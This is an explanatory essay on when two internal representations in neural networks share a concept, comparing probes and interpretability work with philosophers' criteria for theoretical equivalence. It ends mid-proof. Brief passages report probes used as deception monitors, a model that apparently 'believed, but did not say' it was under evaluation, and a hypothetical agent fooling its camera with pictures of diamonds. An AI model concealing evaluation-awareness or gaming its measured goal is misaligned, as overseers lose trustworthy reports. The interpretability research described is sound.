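# When two internal representations in a neural network count as the same concept

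## What is compared when two representations are said to share a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long sequence of simple calculations. Engineers choose the form of the calculations, but training on data determines the values they use, and nobody records what each value is for. Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of trained networks, therefore look for representations, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as a dog, the colour red, or the truth of a statement. They often say that two representations encode the same concept. The two may be in the same network, in different networks, or in a network and a person.

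It is less clear what would make it true that two representations share a concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that studies rarely specify which differences between two representations are only differences of description, so work that appears to concern one representation may test several hypotheses. The meaning of "concept" is somewhat more settled. The word usually refers to content that a system can use across many inputs and tasks, such as "dog" or "true". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that a network may have concepts for which people have no word.

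### Vectors, directions and probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so the list after the tenth layer equals the starting list plus everything the first ten layers added. The list at a given layer is an activity vector. It corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number, usually thousands.

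Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" to show how a concept depends on context, since it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Suppose that a toy network holds only two numbers per token, and that one of its layers gives "bank" the vectors in the second column below. (The last two columns belong to a second network, which comes in shortly.)

| Sentence ending in "bank" | Vector, network A | First number minus second | Vector, network B | First number minus second |
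|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opened an account at the bank | (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 3) | −2 |
| He paid the cheque in at the bank | (5, 3) | 2 | (3, 5) | −2 |
| They fished from the bank | (1, 3) | −2 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Reeds grew along the bank | (3, 5) | −2 | (5, 3) | 2 |

Neither number in network A sorts the sentences on its own, because the value 3 occurs with both meanings, but the difference between the numbers does. Subtracting the average vector for the river sentences, (2, 4), from the average for the financial ones, (4, 2), gives (2, −2), a direction along which the first number rises as the second falls. A probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction. Here the probe multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by −1, adds the results, and answers "financial" if the total is above zero. With real networks, a fitting procedure finds the weights from examples that people have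 labelled, and researchers then test the probe on new examples.

Researchers look for directions because the individual numbers in a real network's vectors tend to respond to several unrelated things. It is still unclear how widely this approach applies. Barez and colleagues treat the match between concepts and directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For instance, networks can represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single direction. A good probe shows that the information is present at a layer, but not that later layers use it. The survey therefore counts a structure as the feature for a concept only if raising or lowering the activity along it also changes the network's behaviour in the matching way. Even then, the network may also use other structures for the concept.

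### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind separate the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical pattern that does the representing, from its content, which is what the pattern stands for. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces how interpretability researchers blur the two when they use the word "feature". In an influential 2020 paper on image networks, Olah and colleagues describe features as things that weights connect, which would be inside the network, but also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of the dog.

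The distinction between content and vehicle splits one research question into two. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what contents networks learn to represent (causal facts about real things, say, or only patterns in how words occur together) and which vehicles carry those contents. A vehicle is often a vector but need not be. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how four fields use the word "representation", starts from any internal state that has content or stands in for something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which no set of points in activity space can be the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same", so one has to look at the operations the network performs.

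Network B in the table shows that a representation's vehicle can change while its content stays the same. It is network A with the two numbers exchanged wherever they occur and the weights of the neighbouring layers adjusted to match, so every input still leads to the same output. The cheque sentence has moved from (5, 3) to (3, 5), which network A used for the reeds sentence. The same list of numbers therefore goes with a river in A and a financial institution in B, and the old probe gets all four sentences wrong. Real transformers allow far more than a swap. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so one can rotate the whole coordinate system and preserve the computation. The axes do matter in other parts of the network, where a non-linear function acts on each number separately.

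Training alone can also change how a network represents a concept, though less drastically. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares networks before and after distillation, a form of training in which a network learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The direction associated with unsafe requests turned by 30° to 35° in the four distilled networks, about as much as other directions did. Yet the probe from the original network kept working, with changes in performance between −0.011 and +0.010. This may be partly because a vector that turns by 30° keeps 87% of its length along the old direction. Some of what carries over may be alarming vocabulary rather than the concept "unsafe", since a classifier that used only short runs of characters in the prompts scored 0.728 on one test set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

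*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which the direction stays the same but its meaning seems to change. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 network yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through space, each with both possible answers, and fitted a probe that separated factual from non-factual answers. Then they put a short exchange about "opposite day" before the questions. After a few turns, the false answers fell on the "factual" side. The probe might only have learned which answer the situation called for, so the researchers fitted a new one on examples that included opposite day. The new probe handled opposite day correctly. But when they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness that a different network had produced, the answers to questions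 like "Do you experience qualia?" (roughly, do you have conscious experiences?) still changed sides, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were.

One reading of this result is that the direction represented "factual" at the start and something else later. Another is that it always represented something like "true according to the character now speaking", and the researchers' label was wrong from the beginning. The second reading fits their suggestion that the network is playing a role cued by the conversation. It also fits their finding that a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when its framing made clear that it was a story. Examining the vector alone cannot show which reading is correct, because the vector is the same under both.

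### Within a network, between networks, and between a network and a person

Even inside one network, shared coordinates guarantee little, as the Gemma experiment shows for two contexts at the same layer, where the coordinates are exactly the same. Vectors at two layers of the residual stream have equal length, but Yao and colleagues warn against comparing them number by number, because a direction at one point in a network has a counterpart at another only relative to an explicit map between the two points, and shared coordinates do not supply one.

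Two networks' vectors usually can't be compared number by number, because they may differ in length and the fortieth number in one has no connection with the fortieth in the other. Researchers have to find a map from one network's vectors to the other's, or compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs, as similarity scores do. They may also look for different kinds of agreement. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks arrive at the same algorithms in different internal codes, from strong universality, where the representations themselves approach a common form, and they find better support for the weak kind. Neither kind establishes what the representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that engineers can call any internal encoding of data a representation, whereas philosophers also ask what gives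 a state one content rather than another, and a match between two networks does not answer that.

Comparing a network's representation with a person's concept is different, because the researcher has no activity vector for the human concept. The researcher instead uses a word, a set of labelled examples and somebody's judgement about new cases. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. Labels on ordinary photographs don't help much in distinguishing cats from cat-shaped things, since nearly every cat in them is also cat-shaped.

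A newer method uses prose descriptions instead of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a network to turn an activity vector into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. Successful rebuilding shows that the text carries information about the vector, but not that its words have their ordinary meaning. The researchers acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and they check their case studies by independent means.

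### The ontology identification problem

AI safety researchers encountered an older, more abstract form of the comparison between a machine's concepts and a person's. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) explains that in computer science, a system's ontology is the way it builds its representation of reality, including the things and properties it uses to describe the world. If programmers define an agent's goal in terms of the objects in its first ontology, and the agent later replaces that ontology, the goal has to be translated into the new one. Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc with first stating this problem, in 2011.

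The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety. An agent is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent's programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them, and the agent represents a carbon atom as a basic object with the type code 6 and a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmers tell the agent to maximise the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then runs experiments and discovers nuclear physics.

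If the agent adopts a new picture made of protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in that picture has type 6, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. If its design instead permits only hypotheses about basic atoms, it must explain the experiments by something like a gigantic computer, itself built of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It will then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. The programmers wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and to carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes) and reported no known candidate formula for it. Even the obvious translation leaves some cases undecided, such as carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition doesn't specify whether it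 counts.

The page distinguishes between not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of and knowing this but still being unable to find diamonds in the agent's representation. The second problem applies directly to neural networks, and it can arise without any new physics if a system finds a more efficient way to represent things. A trained network does not come with type codes, and it may have no separate part that holds its ontology. Defining the goal by what the agent's camera shows does not avoid the problem, because the agent could then put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

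### What hangs on the answer

Probes began as a way to find out what information a network holds and where. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), recent work has turned them into safety monitors for high-stakes conversations or signs of deception. Demand for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted towards immediate safety work partly because its networks now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using their text-based method, have reported cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation.

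Every such use depends on a judgement of sameness. An engineer who fits a monitor to one version of a network and runs it on the next, or fits it on short questions and runs it on long conversations, assumes that the direction still represents the same thing. Calling the result a belief or a lie also matches it with a human concept, and attempts to elicit what a network knows have to begin with that match.

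Philosophers of physics have formal criteria for when two theories that look different are equivalent. There are at least five answers to the similar question of when two representations in neural networks are the same. The behavioural answer requires only identical outputs for identical inputs. A second answer counts two representations as the same if a permitted change of coordinates, such as a rotation, turns one into the other. A third requires them to play the same causal role in the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) contributes a test to this approach that does not require anyone to write down the algorithm. A fourth answer appeals to the structure of the world, which some researchers expect to lead any sufficiently capable learner to the same concepts. The fifth is that no formal match determines what a representation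 is about, and that its content depends on further facts, such as its function or history.

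## How philosophers of physics decide whether two theories say the same thing

People who read Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) in English or French translation learned the same theory as those who read the Latin original. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange rewrote mechanics more thoroughly than a translator would. Newton's method calculates a body's acceleration from the forces on it, while Lagrange's starts from a single quantity related to energy. In standard cases both lead to the same equations of motion. In *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, Weatherall (2018) uses the two methods to ask how to tell a new theory from a new way of writing an old one.

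The main criteria philosophers have proposed are, from least to most demanding, empirical, categorical, Morita and definitional equivalence, although these do not quite form a single scale. Definitional equivalence is the best of the three formal criteria to learn first, because Morita equivalence loosens it and categorical equivalence loosens it further.

### The same predictions

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they apply to the same situations and always make the same predictions there. Newtonian gravity and general relativity are not empirically equivalent, because they predict slightly but measurably different orbits for Mercury. Most philosophers think two theories must be empirically equivalent to say the same thing. In the first two thirds of the twentieth century, some thought this was also enough. One reason was the positivist view that a claim has meaning only if observation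 or mathematical proof could verify it, which implies that theories with the same testable claims have the same meaningful claims.

The criterion is harder to apply than it looks, because one has to match up situations that the two theories describe in different terms. Standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics are the usual example. In Bohmian mechanics particles always have exact positions, and every measurement is ultimately a measurement of position. In the standard version particles never have exact positions, and physicists can measure many other quantities. To show that the predictions agree, one has to redescribe each of those other measurements as a measurement of position, and the argument relies on assumptions about what measuring devices are possible. (John Norton thinks that theories matched this closely are usually either one theory or a pair in which one is clearly preferable.)

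Even if their predictions agree, the two versions differ about the laws of nature, the properties of particles and whether the world is deterministic, so few people regard them as one theory. In the 1970s Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine both looked for a stricter criterion. Glymour, a realist, held that physical theories make claims about more than what people can observe, so if two theories make the same predictions but conflicting claims about the rest of the world, at most one of them is true. Quine wanted to know whether theories with the same predictions are always rivals. According to a talk abstract by Johannesson, he left open whether every theory shares its predictions with two others that contradict each other and are not merely rewordings of one theory. Both proposed that two theories are the same if each can be translated into the other.

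### Definitions in both directions

Glymour made this precise with definitional equivalence, which logicians already used. It applies to theories in first-order logic, a formal language with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A theory's signature is the vocabulary it adds to these logical words, and the theory is a set of sentences in that vocabulary, called axioms. A model of the theory is a collection of things, with an interpretation of the signature, that makes all the axioms true.

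Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, mention an example that is small enough to check by hand. One can describe things in a line, such as the whole numbers, with the symbol < ("less than") or with the symbol ≤ ("less than or equal to"). The strict theory has the signature {<} and three axioms:

- Nothing is less than itself.
- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- Of any two different things, one is less than the other.

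The non-strict theory has the signature {≤} and these axioms:

- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- For any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

The theories have no symbol in common, so they cannot be compared by checking whether they prove the same sentences. Comparing them requires adding explicit definitions, which state in a theory's original vocabulary exactly when a new symbol applies. The strict theory can define "x ≤ y" as "x < y or x = y", and the non-strict theory can define "x < y" as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". A theory together with such definitions is a definitional extension of the original. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if they have a common definitional extension, which means that each can define the other's symbols so that the two extended theories prove exactly the same sentences.

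The strict theory defines x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y". Two different things cannot satisfy both x ≤ y and y ≤ x, because then x < y and y < x, and so x < x, which the first axiom rules out. The other two non-strict axioms follow directly if we treat the cases where things are equal separately. The non-strict theory's definition of x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y" must also hold. That condition expands to "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y", which reduces to x < y.

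In the other direction, the non-strict theory's definition of < implies that nothing is less than itself, because nothing differs from itself. If x < y and y < z, then x ≤ z, and x cannot equal z, because then x ≤ y and y ≤ x would make x and y equal. The formula "x < y or x = y" expands to "(x ≤ y and x ≠ y) or x = y", which is the same as x ≤ y, because everything is ≤ itself. The two theories are therefore definitionally equivalent. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the relation < holds of (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Translating into ≤ adds (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and translating back removes them.

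A theory can define a name c as "the thing that is F" only if it already proves that exactly one thing is F, and definitions of functions have to meet a similar condition. Under these conditions, a definitional extension adds only vocabulary. It proves no new sentences in the old vocabulary, any of its sentences can be rewritten in the old vocabulary, and every model of the old theory expands to a model of the extended one in exactly one way. Li (2025) calls the extra structure a "free lunch" in *Theoretical Equivalence as Representational Equivalence*.

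Quine's proposal was less strict. Besides empirical equivalence, he required only that reinterpreting the predicates of one theory could make it logically equivalent to the other. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that the formal part of this proposal counts some theories as equivalent when they are not. Suppose the axioms of one theory are that exactly one thing exists and that it has the properties p and q, while those of another are that exactly one thing exists and that it has p. Reinterpreting "p" in the second theory as "p and q" turns it into the first. Yet only the first theory settles whether the thing has q. The repair is to require a translation in each direction, such that translating a sentence there and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original.

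Even this repair does not always agree with Glymour's criterion. Suppose that in one theory exactly one thing exists and it has p, and in another exactly one thing exists and it lacks p. Exchanging "p" and "not p" translates each theory into the other and back. But the two contradict each other, so they have no common definitional extension. Renaming the second theory's property r removes the conflict, because each theory can then define the other's property as the absence of its own. The result under Glymour's criterion therefore depends on whether "p" counts as the same word in both theories. Li avoids the problem by defining the criterion only for theories that share no vocabulary. The two networks with the word "bank" present a similar choice, because comparing their numbers directly treats the numbers as shared vocabulary.

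### New kinds of object

Logicians divide the things a theory is about into sorts, such as points and lines. An explicit definition can introduce a new property of existing things but not a new sort, so definitionally equivalent theories must have the same sorts. Barrett and Halvorson think this is too strict. Euclidean geometry can be formulated with points alone, with lines alone, or with both, and there is good reason to regard these as versions of one geometry.

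Morita equivalence, named after the mathematician Kiiti Morita, also allows definitions of new sorts. As Tsementzis (2015), in *A Syntactic Characterization of Morita Equivalence*, lists them, there are four ways to form one:

- A product sort consists of ordered pairs of old things.
- A coproduct sort pools the things of two old sorts while keeping them distinct.
- A subsort consists of the old things that meet some condition.
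- A quotient sort treats old things as one whenever they stand in a suitable relation.

To obtain lines from points, one can form all pairs of points (a product), keep the pairs whose points differ (a subsort), and treat two pairs as one object when all four points lie on one line (a quotient). Each step uses the sort that the previous step produced, so Morita equivalence permits a chain of extensions before the two theories become logically equivalent. Tsementzis proved that, for theories in a suitable standard form, the criterion agrees with one that Johnstone had defined in topos theory for quite different reasons. This suggests that the criterion does more than handle a few awkward examples.

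Barrett and Halvorson also give a simpler case. One theory has a single sort, and its axioms say that everything is p or q, nothing is both, and each property applies to something. The other theory has two sorts and no axioms. The first is like a single list of animals, each marked as a cat or a dog, and the second is like separate lists of cats and dogs. Someone with the single list can divide it into a subsort of cats and a subsort of dogs, and someone with the separate lists can combine them and define "cat" as "came from the cats' list". Both end up with the same extended theory, so the original theories are Morita equivalent, though not definitionally equivalent.

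Translation becomes slightly harder. In the example, a formula such as "this entry in the cats' list is that animal in the single list" has no counterpart in the single-list theory until we specify how new objects correspond to old ones. Every complete sentence, such as "there are at least two cats", still has an equivalent.

Two people or machines can therefore start from different lists of basic objects without disagreeing about anything. Arbital's diamond-making agent also has to construct its old objects from new ones. But its two theories are not equivalent, because only the new one distinguishes carbon-14 from ordinary carbon.

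### Matching whole collections of models

Explicit definitions need a formal language, and physicists rarely write their theories in one. They usually specify a collection of mathematical structures, called models, each of which can represent a physical situation. Hans Halvorson and James Owen Weatherall therefore proposed using category theory to compare these collections of models.

A category consists of objects and of arrows between them. For a theory, the objects are its models, and an arrow from one model to another is a map that preserves the structure the theory is concerned with. One can follow one arrow by another, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. A functor assigns to each object and arrow in one category an object and arrow in another, in a way that respects identities and successive arrows. Two theories are categorically equivalent if there is a functor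 between their categories of models with three properties:

- It is full, meaning that every arrow between the counterparts of two models comes from an arrow between the models themselves.
- It is faithful, meaning that it never sends two different arrows between the same pair of models to one arrow.
- It is essentially surjective, meaning that every model of the second theory is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) the counterpart of some model of the first.

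The functor may send several models to one counterpart, provided that arrows already mark those models as isomorphic.

Barrett and Halvorson proved that Morita equivalent theories are always categorically equivalent, but that categorically equivalent theories are not always Morita equivalent. Their counterexample uses two theories of a world containing exactly one thing, which may have or lack each of infinitely many properties. The first theory has no further axioms. The second adds that if the thing has property number 0, it has all the others too. A model of either theory is in effect an infinite list of yeses and noes, one for each property. The second theory has only one model whose list starts with yes, but lists that start with no can continue in any way, so both theories have the same infinite number of models. An arrow between models must preserve every yes and every no, so no arrow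 connects two different lists. Since there are only trivial arrows to match, any one-to-one pairing of the two theories' models is an equivalence.

In the second theory, however, the single sentence "it has property 0" determines everything else about the world. No consistent sentence in the first theory can do this, since a sentence mentions only finitely many properties. Because of this difference, the theories are not Morita equivalent, even though they are categorically equivalent.

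Halvorson's chapter *Semantic Metalogic Redux* (2019) suggests that the problem lies in functors that pair models arbitrarily. A functor that comes from a translation between theories uses the same definition in every case to build the new model out of the old one. Laurenz Hudetz has proposed adding a requirement of this kind to the criterion. Weatherall replies that the addition may be unnecessary if the category has enough arrows. In the category of sets and functions, each function from a one-element set into another set picks out one member of that set, so the set's members can already be identified from the arrows. Sarita Rosenstock treats categorical equivalence more modestly, as a way to test a relationship that someone has already proposed between two theories they understand.

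### Gravity as a force and as curvature

Glymour illustrated his criterion with two versions of Newton's theory of gravity, which Weatherall (2014) re-examines in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* In the force version, spacetime is flat and each point has a number φ, the gravitational potential. The density of matter, ρ, constrains the potential through Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πρ (in units where the gravitational constant is 1). Bodies accelerate down the slope of the potential, with acceleration −∇φ.

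Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed the curved version of Newtonian gravity in the 1920s. It has no gravitational potential. Instead, matter curves spacetime according to R_ab = 4πρ t_a t_b, where R_ab describes curvature and t_a picks out the direction of time. A falling body follows a geodesic, the straightest path in the curved spacetime, so gravity does not accelerate it.

Andrzej Trautman proved in 1965 that each model of the force version has exactly one curved counterpart with the same matter and the same paths for falling bodies. He also proved that every curved model meeting certain conditions has a counterpart in the force version. If a model's empirical content is the paths that bodies take given the matter around them, the two versions are empirically equivalent. But a curved model has more than one counterpart in the force version.

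Suppose that, in one force model, a ball near the ground accelerates downwards at 10 metres per second squared. We can get another model by adding a uniform gravitational field throughout the universe that contributes a further 3 downwards, and changing the standard of unaccelerated motion so that what now counts as unaccelerated is accelerating upwards at 3 by the old standard. The ball accelerates at 13 by the new standard, which is 10 by the old one, and its path is the same. The curved version contains only the combined effect of the gravitational field and the standard of unaccelerated motion. *Classical General Relativity* describes that version as replacing two gauge quantities, which we can change together with no physical effect, with their sum.

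Glymour concluded that the two versions are not equivalent, because translating from curvature to force does not give a unique result. David Zaret objected that the versions are intuitively synonymous, and Spirtes and Glymour defended Glymour's conclusion in *Space-Time and Synonymy* (1982).

### Potentials and fields in electromagnetism

Weatherall tests Glymour's argument on two theories of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. One describes the electromagnetic field F directly. The other describes a potential A, whose changes across space and time determine the field.

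If three points spaced a metre apart along a line have electric potentials of 0, 10 and 20 volts, the field strength is 10 volts per metre. Raising each potential by 5 volts leaves the differences between them, and therefore the field, unchanged. More generally, one can add to the potential any quantity that contributes nothing to the field. Physicists call such a change a gauge transformation and regard both potentials as representing the same situation. Because each field goes with many potentials, Glymour's argument would count electromagnetism written in terms of fields and electromagnetism written in terms of potentials as different theories, just as it did for the two versions of gravity. Weatherall takes this as evidence that Glymour's criterion is too strict.

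One could remove the ambiguity by treating all the potentials that yield the same field as a single model. Weatherall's other approach keeps the potentials separate but adds the gauge transformations as arrows between them. An arrow from potential A to potential A′ is a pair (χ, G), where χ is a transformation of spacetime that preserves distances and durations, such as a rotation, and G is the change of gauge. A functor to the field version sends each potential to its field and each pair (χ, G) to χ alone.

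The functor meets all three conditions. It is essentially surjective because every field has at least one potential. To show that it is full, suppose χ carries the field of A onto the field of A′. Once χ has aligned the potentials, they have the same field, so they differ only by a permitted G, and (χ, G) is the required arrow. The functor is faithful because A, A′ and χ together determine G. The two versions are therefore categorically equivalent. Without the gauge arrows, the functor is not full. For example, the potentials (0, 10, 20) and (5, 15, 25) have the same field, but no arrow between them corresponds to the identity arrow on that field.

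The same choice arises for gravity. The force version is not equivalent to the curved version if force models with different potentials represent different situations, but it is equivalent if those models are related like gauge-equivalent potentials in electromagnetism, so that only the combined effect matters. These two readings of the force version use the same equations but are not equivalent to each other.

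Treating the gravitational potential as real is closer to how physicists have traditionally understood Newton's theory. But that reading draws distinctions that no experiment could detect, and it leads to contradictions in a universe filled evenly with matter. Weatherall leans towards the gauge reading but does not rely on it. Equivalence also depends on which models one includes. If matter occupies only a limited region and the gravitational field fades to nothing far away, one can no longer add a uniform field everywhere, and both readings of the force version are equivalent to the curved version.

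On the gauge reading, a theory with flat spacetime and a theory with curved spacetime are equivalent. Weatherall thinks it is probably tenable to object that the two cannot both be true, since spacetime is either curved or it isn't. But he thinks this objection assumes that the distinction makes sense before looking at the theories, when the best guide to which distinctions make sense is the structure of successful theories and the relations between them. He does not claim that the geometry of spacetime is always a matter of convention. In *The Geometry of Conventionality*, Weatherall and Manchak show that adding an ordinary force field allows one geometry to be exchanged for another in Newtonian gravity, but not in relativity.

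In both examples, the formal test gives a result only after someone has decided which models count as the same, because that decision determines the arrows between them. Yao and colleagues found that much work on neural networks leaves out the corresponding decision. Philosophers disagree about when a symmetry justifies counting two models as the same.

### How the criteria relate

For theories in first-order logic, definitional equivalence implies Morita equivalence, which implies categorical equivalence. Other criteria do not fit neatly into this sequence. *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (2022) mentions bi-interpretability, which logicians use alongside Morita equivalence as a weaker form of definitional equivalence.

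Two theories can also pass a formal test and still make different predictions. The same mathematics describes a pollen grain jostled by a fluid and the price of a stock, so replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other. Lawrence Sklar raised this kind of objection to Glymour in 1982. Weatherall's criterion therefore requires a functor that also preserves empirical content. Dualities are exact matches between theories that may look very different. De Haro and Cinti (2026) report in *Dualities in Physics* that most philosophers who work on them now require agreement in interpretation as well as a formal match.

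The table lists the criteria from least to most demanding. Its last column is only an analogy and does not come from the literature on physical theories.

| Criterion | What has to stay the same | Translations it permits | Closest question about networks (analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical equivalence | Predictions, wherever the theories apply | Any way of matching situations that makes the predictions agree | Do the two networks give the same output for every input? |
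| Categorical equivalence | The pattern of arrows among models and, in Weatherall's version, empirical content | Any full, faithful and essentially surjective functor, even one without a general recipe | Does a map between the two networks' activity match up the changes of description that researchers disregard in each? |
| Morita equivalence | Which complete sentences each theory proves, after translation | Explicit definitions of symbols and of new sorts | Can researchers construct each network's features from the other's if they may combine, divide and merge them? |
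| Definitional equivalence | Which sentences each theory proves, after translation, and the sorts of object | Explicit definitions of symbols only | Can researchers define every feature of each network in terms of the other's, without new units, and recover the original features by translating back? |

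## The view that identical behaviour settles it

Suppose that two networks give the same output for every input. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, begin from this thought experiment and ask what the two networks must then share internally. If their concepts differed, the difference would never show in their behaviour, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for it. Philosophers have made a similar argument about physical theories, and its best version does not rely on the positivists' view of meaning.

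### Norton's argument

Norton's *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003) responds to the claim that every theory has a rival that all possible evidence supports equally well. Philosophers often defend this claim by presenting pairs of theories whose predictions match exactly. Norton thinks this strategy defeats itself.

Proving that two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences. That description will almost certainly use each theory's central theoretical terms, because a theory whose predictions could all be summarised without mentioning its fields or particles would not need them. A proof short enough for a journal article must therefore relate the theoretical terms of one theory to those of the other, and this is likely to succeed only if the two have similar structures.

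Sometimes the structures convert into each other without loss. Norton's example is wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, two early forms of quantum theory, and he regards such pairs as strong candidates for being one theory. More often, one theory contains something the other lacks. The extra part is probably superfluous, since the other theory makes the same predictions without it. Newton's mechanics, for instance, included a state of absolute rest, but its predictions are the same whichever steady motion counts as rest. Physicists now leave absolute rest out and treat the versions as one theory.

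Norton limits the argument in two ways. It applies only to pairs of theories whose match can be demonstrated briefly, and it shows only that they may well be one theory, since a determined believer can always insist that the extra structure is real. He also thinks some structure must stay. Someone could make a theory in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils, match the predictions of ordinary geology, but only by using the ancient past to work out which fossils there should be and then denying that this past happened. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment". So even on his view, matching predictions are not enough, and one also has to examine how each theory arrives at them.

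### Two replies

*The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) objects to the step that removes extra structure. It compares standard particle physics with a theory that adds an undetectable dragon in a garage. The two theories make the same predictions, but if scientists invent a dragon detector in a hundred years, it will turn out that the theories were different all along. Anyone who calls them one theory, on the grounds that the dragon was never a serious part of the second, is therefore betting that the dragon does not exist.

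Treating two things as the same because they behave identically can be a good bet. Moving a magnet past a conductor produces the same current as moving the conductor past the magnet, although the physics of 1905 explained the two cases differently. Einstein treated them as one situation and gave up the idea that either object was really at rest. Frost-Arnold and Magnus offer no rule for when to do this, but they give two considerations. Dismissing neutrinos before there were neutrino detectors would have been rash, because scientists had reason to expect that neutrinos would become detectable. It is also unwise to drop structure that is helping scientists develop a theory. In their account, Norton's example of wave and matrix mechanics fits less neatly, because physicists began to treat the two as one theory in 1926, before they made the same predictions, and the decision was justified only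 by what it led to.

Bradley (2018), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, presents a counterexample. Hendrik Lorentz believed that light and other electromagnetic waves travel through a medium called the ether. In the final form of his theory, motion through the ether shrinks measuring rods and slows clocks just enough that no one can detect the ether. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without an ether, so Norton classes the ether's state of rest as superfluous.

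Bradley checks what happens if one removes absolute rest from Lorentz's theory. In the remaining spacetime, all observers still agree about which events are simultaneous, and the laws of electromagnetism cannot be formulated. To arrive at Einstein's theory, one also has to change what simultaneity means. Newton's theory of gravity is different because its laws still work without absolute rest. In Lorentz's theory, moreover, the ether is undetectable because of the way things interact with it. Bradley accepts that Einstein's spacetime has less structure overall, but concludes that something can be undetectable and still be essential to a theory.

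### What identical outputs fix in the last layer

A theorem about neural networks supports the behavioural view more directly than Norton's argument does. Several groups have proved versions of it, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a unified proof. The theorem concerns networks that choose among a fixed set of outputs, such as the next token in a text or the label of an image.

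Let f(x) be the network's final activity vector for the input x, with M numbers in it. Each possible output y has its own vector g(y), also with M numbers. The network multiplies the matching numbers in f(x) and g(y) and adds the results to get a score, f(x)·g(y), and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, as do many image classifiers.

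The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which means that the network must use every dimension of its final layer. Given a reference output y₀, there must be M other outputs whose differences from it, g(y) − g(y₀), are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The same must hold for the differences between the final vectors of some M inputs and the final vector of a reference input.

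The toy network A, which held two numbers for the word "bank", shows what can go wrong when the condition fails. Suppose it chooses among three next words, with the vectors (1, −1) for "teller", (−1, 1) for "fishing" and (0, 0) for "the". All three scores depend only on the first number minus the second, so a network that stored (50, 48) for the cheque sentence instead of (5, 3) would behave identically. Yet no linear map would turn one network's four vectors into the other's. The condition holds if "the" has the vector (1, 0) instead. The stored vector (3, 1) then gives the scores 2, −2 and 3, and someone who knew the output vectors and the differences between these scores could work out both stored numbers.

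Suppose a second network, with final vectors f′(x) and output vectors g′(y) of the same length M, gives the same probabilities as the first for all inputs and outputs. The proof has four steps.

1. Taking logarithms gives f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x).
2. Subtracting the same equation for y₀ removes the Z terms, which do not depend on the output. This leaves f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)].
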